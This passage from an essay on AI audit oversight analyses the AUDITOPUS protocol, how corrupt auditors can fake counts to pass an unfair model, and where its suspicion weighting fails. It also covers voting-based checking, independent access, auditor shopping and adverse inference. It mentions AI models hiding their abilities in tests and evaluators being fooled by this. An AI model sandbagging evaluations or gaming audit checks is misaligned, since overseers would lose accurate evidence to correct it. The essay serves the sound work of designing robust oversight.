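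In AUDITOPUS, auditors exchange counts instead of conclusions. Each auditor sends four numbers: for each of the two groups, the number of queries they made and the number that got the decision in question. Adding up everyone's numbers gives the same gap between the groups that one auditor would find with all the samples, without anyone having to reveal individual records.

### Two false reports among 22

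Because nobody sees anyone else's queries, a corrupt auditor can invent the four numbers. In the simplest version of the toxicity test, where every auditor reported once, twenty honest auditors had about 57,300 comments in total, and about 17,600 of those mentioned Muslims. Two corrupt auditors then each reported a large batch of comments about Muslims, none of them flagged. This moved the estimate from −0.23 into the fair range, and a third corrupt auditor pushed it past zero.

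About 12,200 invented comments are enough to lower the flagged share of comments about Muslims from 43.6 to 25.8 percent, which is within 0.05 of the figure for Christians. The false reports don't look absurd, since an honest auditor might also have a sample that mentions only Muslims.

The usual defence is to trust the majority, for example by taking the median of all the auditors' results or by dropping the highest and lowest before averaging (a trimmed mean). But an honest auditor with an unusual sample can also look like an outlier, and dropping that auditor's result loses evidence about people nobody else tested. In a second test, where a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies, every auditor was honest, yet the median passed a moderately unfair model in 15 percent of runs and the trimmed mean passed it in 20 percent.

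### Checking auditors against their own past

AUDITOPUS compares each auditor with their own earlier reports. The audit runs in rounds, and in each round every auditor makes 300 new queries and sends signed running totals to a few others, who pass them on. The auditors then check three things about each colleague's latest round: the share of queries that concerned group A, and the rate of positive decisions in each group. For each of these, they work out how many standard deviations the new figure is from what the colleague's own history predicts. The largest of the three is the suspicion score *S*, up to a maximum of 8. The round then counts with weight

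1 / (1 + *S*)²

An honest auditor draws at random from the same sample every time, so *S* is usually low. A round that is one standard deviation off has a weight of a quarter, and one at the maximum score has a weight of 1/81. Biswas and colleagues expect a corrupt auditor to score high, because it has to keep changing its false results to cancel the honest ones as new reports arrive. For example, an auditor might first report that the model flags half of all comments about Christians, then claim that it flagged 150 out of 150, which is about 12 standard deviations off. The protocol never expels anyone, and a good record doesn't give later lies any extra weight.

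The researchers tested this with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 corrupt ones. The table shows how often an unfair model passed.

| Decision and groups | True gap | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: Christians and Muslims | −0.23 | 95 percent | 42 percent | 63 percent | 0 |
| Toxic: Christians and Jews | −0.19 | 99 percent | 33 percent | 35 percent | 0 |
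| Toxic: Black and white people | −0.06 | 97 percent | 68 percent | 80 percent | 78 percent |
| Nurse: men and women | −0.27 | 95 percent | 5 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Physician: women and men | −0.15 | 97 percent | 46 percent | 71 percent | 0 |
| Teacher: men and women | −0.06 | 100 percent | 20 percent | 53 percent | 9 percent |

AUDITOPUS cut the average error by 78 percent compared with no defence. It never passed a model with a gap of 0.15 or more, even when 19 of the 39 auditors (49 percent) were corrupt.

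Models just outside the fair range are much harder to catch. In the toxicity test on comments about Black and white people, the model passed in half of the runs with no corrupt auditors and in every run with 19. Giving less weight to honest auditors who had an unlucky round shifted the estimate by about 0.01, equal to the model's distance from the fair range. A regulator should treat a result that close to the edge of the range as undecided.

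### What the protocol takes for granted

Biswas and colleagues assume that someone approves the auditors before they join. Otherwise a developer could sign up a hundred fake ones. But whoever approves them could also pack the group, which is the same danger that a captured licensing body poses.

They also assume that the developer can't recognise the auditors' queries. If it could, it might give auditors fairer answers than it gives customers, and even honest auditors would then report that customers get fairer answers than they do.

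A third assumption is that corrupt auditors each work with the developer but not with one another. That seems unlikely, because a developer that had recruited several auditors would have good reason to coordinate them.

Corrupt auditors who lie consistently may be a bigger problem. If one reports 300 unflagged comments about Muslims in every round, the formula gives that auditor a weight of about two-thirds by the eleventh round, well above the quarter that an honest auditor gets for being one standard deviation off. Biswas and colleagues reply that a consistent liar can't adjust to the honest results. But a developer can measure its own model's gap in advance and tell the auditor roughly how much to misreport. All the attackers in the experiments adjusted their numbers every round, so the results don't show how well the defence works against a consistent liar.

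The protocol also does not protect against auditors being silenced, since it assumes that everyone stays connected until the end. If a developer frightened away the auditor who tested the heated website in the earlier example, the remaining gap would be +0.04 and the model would pass, even though nobody had reported a false number. Auditors should therefore publish a list of who joined and what kind of sample each one had, so that readers can see when someone is missing.

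### What a pooled number can't settle

AUDITOPUS protects a measurement that the auditors have already agreed on, but it doesn't help them determine whether they chose the right one. In the occupation test, the model labelled 30 percent of women in health care as nurses, but only 2.8 percent of men, and the researchers call this "very unfair". But if the women in the sample were nurses far more often than the men, a model that labelled everyone correctly would also have a large gap. Someone who cares about accuracy might instead check whether the model recognises male nurses as reliably as female ones. AUDITOPUS could pool the counts for that measure too, as long as the auditors knew everyone's real occupation.

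The two websites raise the same problem. The developer could point out that on each website the model is slightly harder on group A. People in group B could reply that the model flags nearly half of the comments about them. Both statements are true, and more data wouldn't show which one a regulator should act on.

In AUDITOPUS, whoever commissions the audit sets the tolerance and decides how to combine the auditors' final estimates. The commissioner could pass both models with gaps of −0.06 by raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.07, without corrupting an auditor.

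Some systems combine the auditors' judgments into one verdict. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose splitting an AI model's written reasoning into pieces for programs, AI models and human experts to check. The checkers then vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the money the checker has put at risk. Huang and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the result is correct even if 30 percent of participants are hostile.

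Voting suits questions that have a right answer. In the paper's example, two AI models calculate the same correct stroke-risk score for a patient, but one gets there by confusing the patient's age with other figures in the notes. Any careful reader can see the mistake. Voting works less well for deciding whether a model failed a test on purpose or through lack of skill, because competent auditors may reasonably disagree. If being in the minority could cost them money, they would also have a reason to conform, so one reading could be imposed without anyone making threats.

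### Keeping readings separate

A joint report can carry many organisations' names even if some of them couldn't have reached their own conclusions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In all three, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

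In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the reports, the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. The automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice its mistakes had the least control over it. National wealth doesn't fully explain this, since there is no record of Canada running a model in any of the tests either. The documents don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

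To disagree in an informed way, an overseer needs their own access to the raw evidence. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. The accounts of the Hugging Face attack differed usefully because some drew on evidence that OpenAI did not control.

When the evidence has to come from the developer, auditors need a way to tell whether someone has altered it. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that the developer sign its records as it creates them and give an outside witness a digital fingerprint of the log, so that any later change would show. Even an authentic log may be incomplete, so the developer should also state what it left out and why.

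Giving every auditor deep access would be expensive and would make leaks more likely. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal to many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. The two groups can work together. For example, if the embedded team reports that a safeguard blocks nearly all dangerous requests, outsiders can test that claim on the released model without seeing any secrets.

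Each overseer also needs a separate right to publish, because one compromised member can delay a joint report that all of them must approve. Adan and colleagues want publication rights to be a basic condition of joint testing. When an auditor and a developer disagree about what to remove from a report, Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the dispute to arbitration so that the developer doesn't decide alone.

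Dissent is more informative if auditors write down their conclusions before they see each other's. Huang and colleagues' system has a step called commit-reveal, in which voters typically submit sealed votes and open them only after everyone has voted. Auditors could do the same with their draft conclusions. Anyone who changed their mind afterwards could explain why, which would help readers tell persuasion from pressure. Brundage and colleagues also propose recording the company's objections and the auditors' answers.

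Overseers in different countries are harder to silence all at once, because a court order or visa ban in one country may not affect overseers elsewhere. This protection works only if each overseer also has separate access to what they audit.

Some overseers should have no contract with the developer. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, point out that the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms, while the AI Act created no similar right for AI systems. They want the law to give researchers and civil society groups access to AI models and data, and to open platform data to journalists as well. A legal right would be better than an invitation because the developer couldn't withdraw it after a bad report.

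### Shopping for a favourable reading

Adding evaluators makes it harder for a developer to silence all of them, but easier to find a lenient one to quote. The first section's evaluator wrongly endorses "lacks the skill" 20 percent of the time when a model is hiding its ability. With five such evaluators working independently, the developer has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one false endorsement, and with ten it has an 89 percent chance.

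A reader who knows that the developer could have picked the endorsement from five evaluators' reports should move from even odds to only about 1.5 to 1 that the model lacks the skill, instead of the first section's 4.5 to 1. But if all five reports are public and the other four disagree, the odds are about 900 to 1 that the model is hiding its ability, assuming the evaluators judged independently. The harm comes from selective publication, so it is not a good reason to have fewer evaluators.

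A developer can also shop for a favourable auditor before the audit starts. Vague audit rules leave a lot to the auditor's discretion, and *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) warns that this creates a market in which online platforms choose auditors by the benchmarks they use. A developer that knows an evaluator's methods can often predict the result without asking the evaluator for a favour.

A public register would make both kinds of shopping easier to spot. Before an audit began, the developer would have to record who the auditor was, what question they would answer and which tests they planned to run. Readers could then see if a report never appeared. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance, though mainly to stop auditors from adjusting their criteria once they have seen the results. Finished reports could include the details on the *Audit Cards* (2025) checklist,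 including how the auditors were chosen, whether the company had paid them before and which parts of the system they couldn't examine. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, adds that evaluators should state why they designed a test, which helps readers judge whether the measure fits the question.

A register wouldn't show whether a developer had informally sounded out several auditors and then registered only the friendliest. Assigning auditors by lottery would deal with that better.

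### When a developer calls the matter unsettled

A developer can also argue that nobody should act yet because the experts disagree. This argument is sometimes fair. If two good teams read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions, a regulator that announced a single answer would be claiming more than it knew.

A regulator can act before the auditors agree if it has already decided what happens when they disagree. It could ask each side to name a test result that would change its mind, then have a third team run that test. If the auditors agree on the facts but disagree about which measure matters, more testing won't help. The regulator or the legislature should choose the measure, and do so before anyone knows which developers it will favour.

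A single objection shouldn't automatically stop a release. If five auditors each have an independent 10 percent chance of mistakenly objecting to a safe model, at least one will object 41 percent of the time. A short delay while another team checks the objection is easier to justify, particularly if the possible harm is severe. For a minor fault, the developer could release the model and publish both assessments with it.

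Sometimes a third team cannot check because only the developer has the model or the records. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). The same principle could apply to disputes between auditors. If a developer withheld the evidence needed to settle a question about a catastrophic risk, it could not then defend itself by saying the question was unsettled. If the developer had a good reason to keep the material from the auditors, for example because it included a recipe for a weapon, it could show the material to a government laboratory instead.
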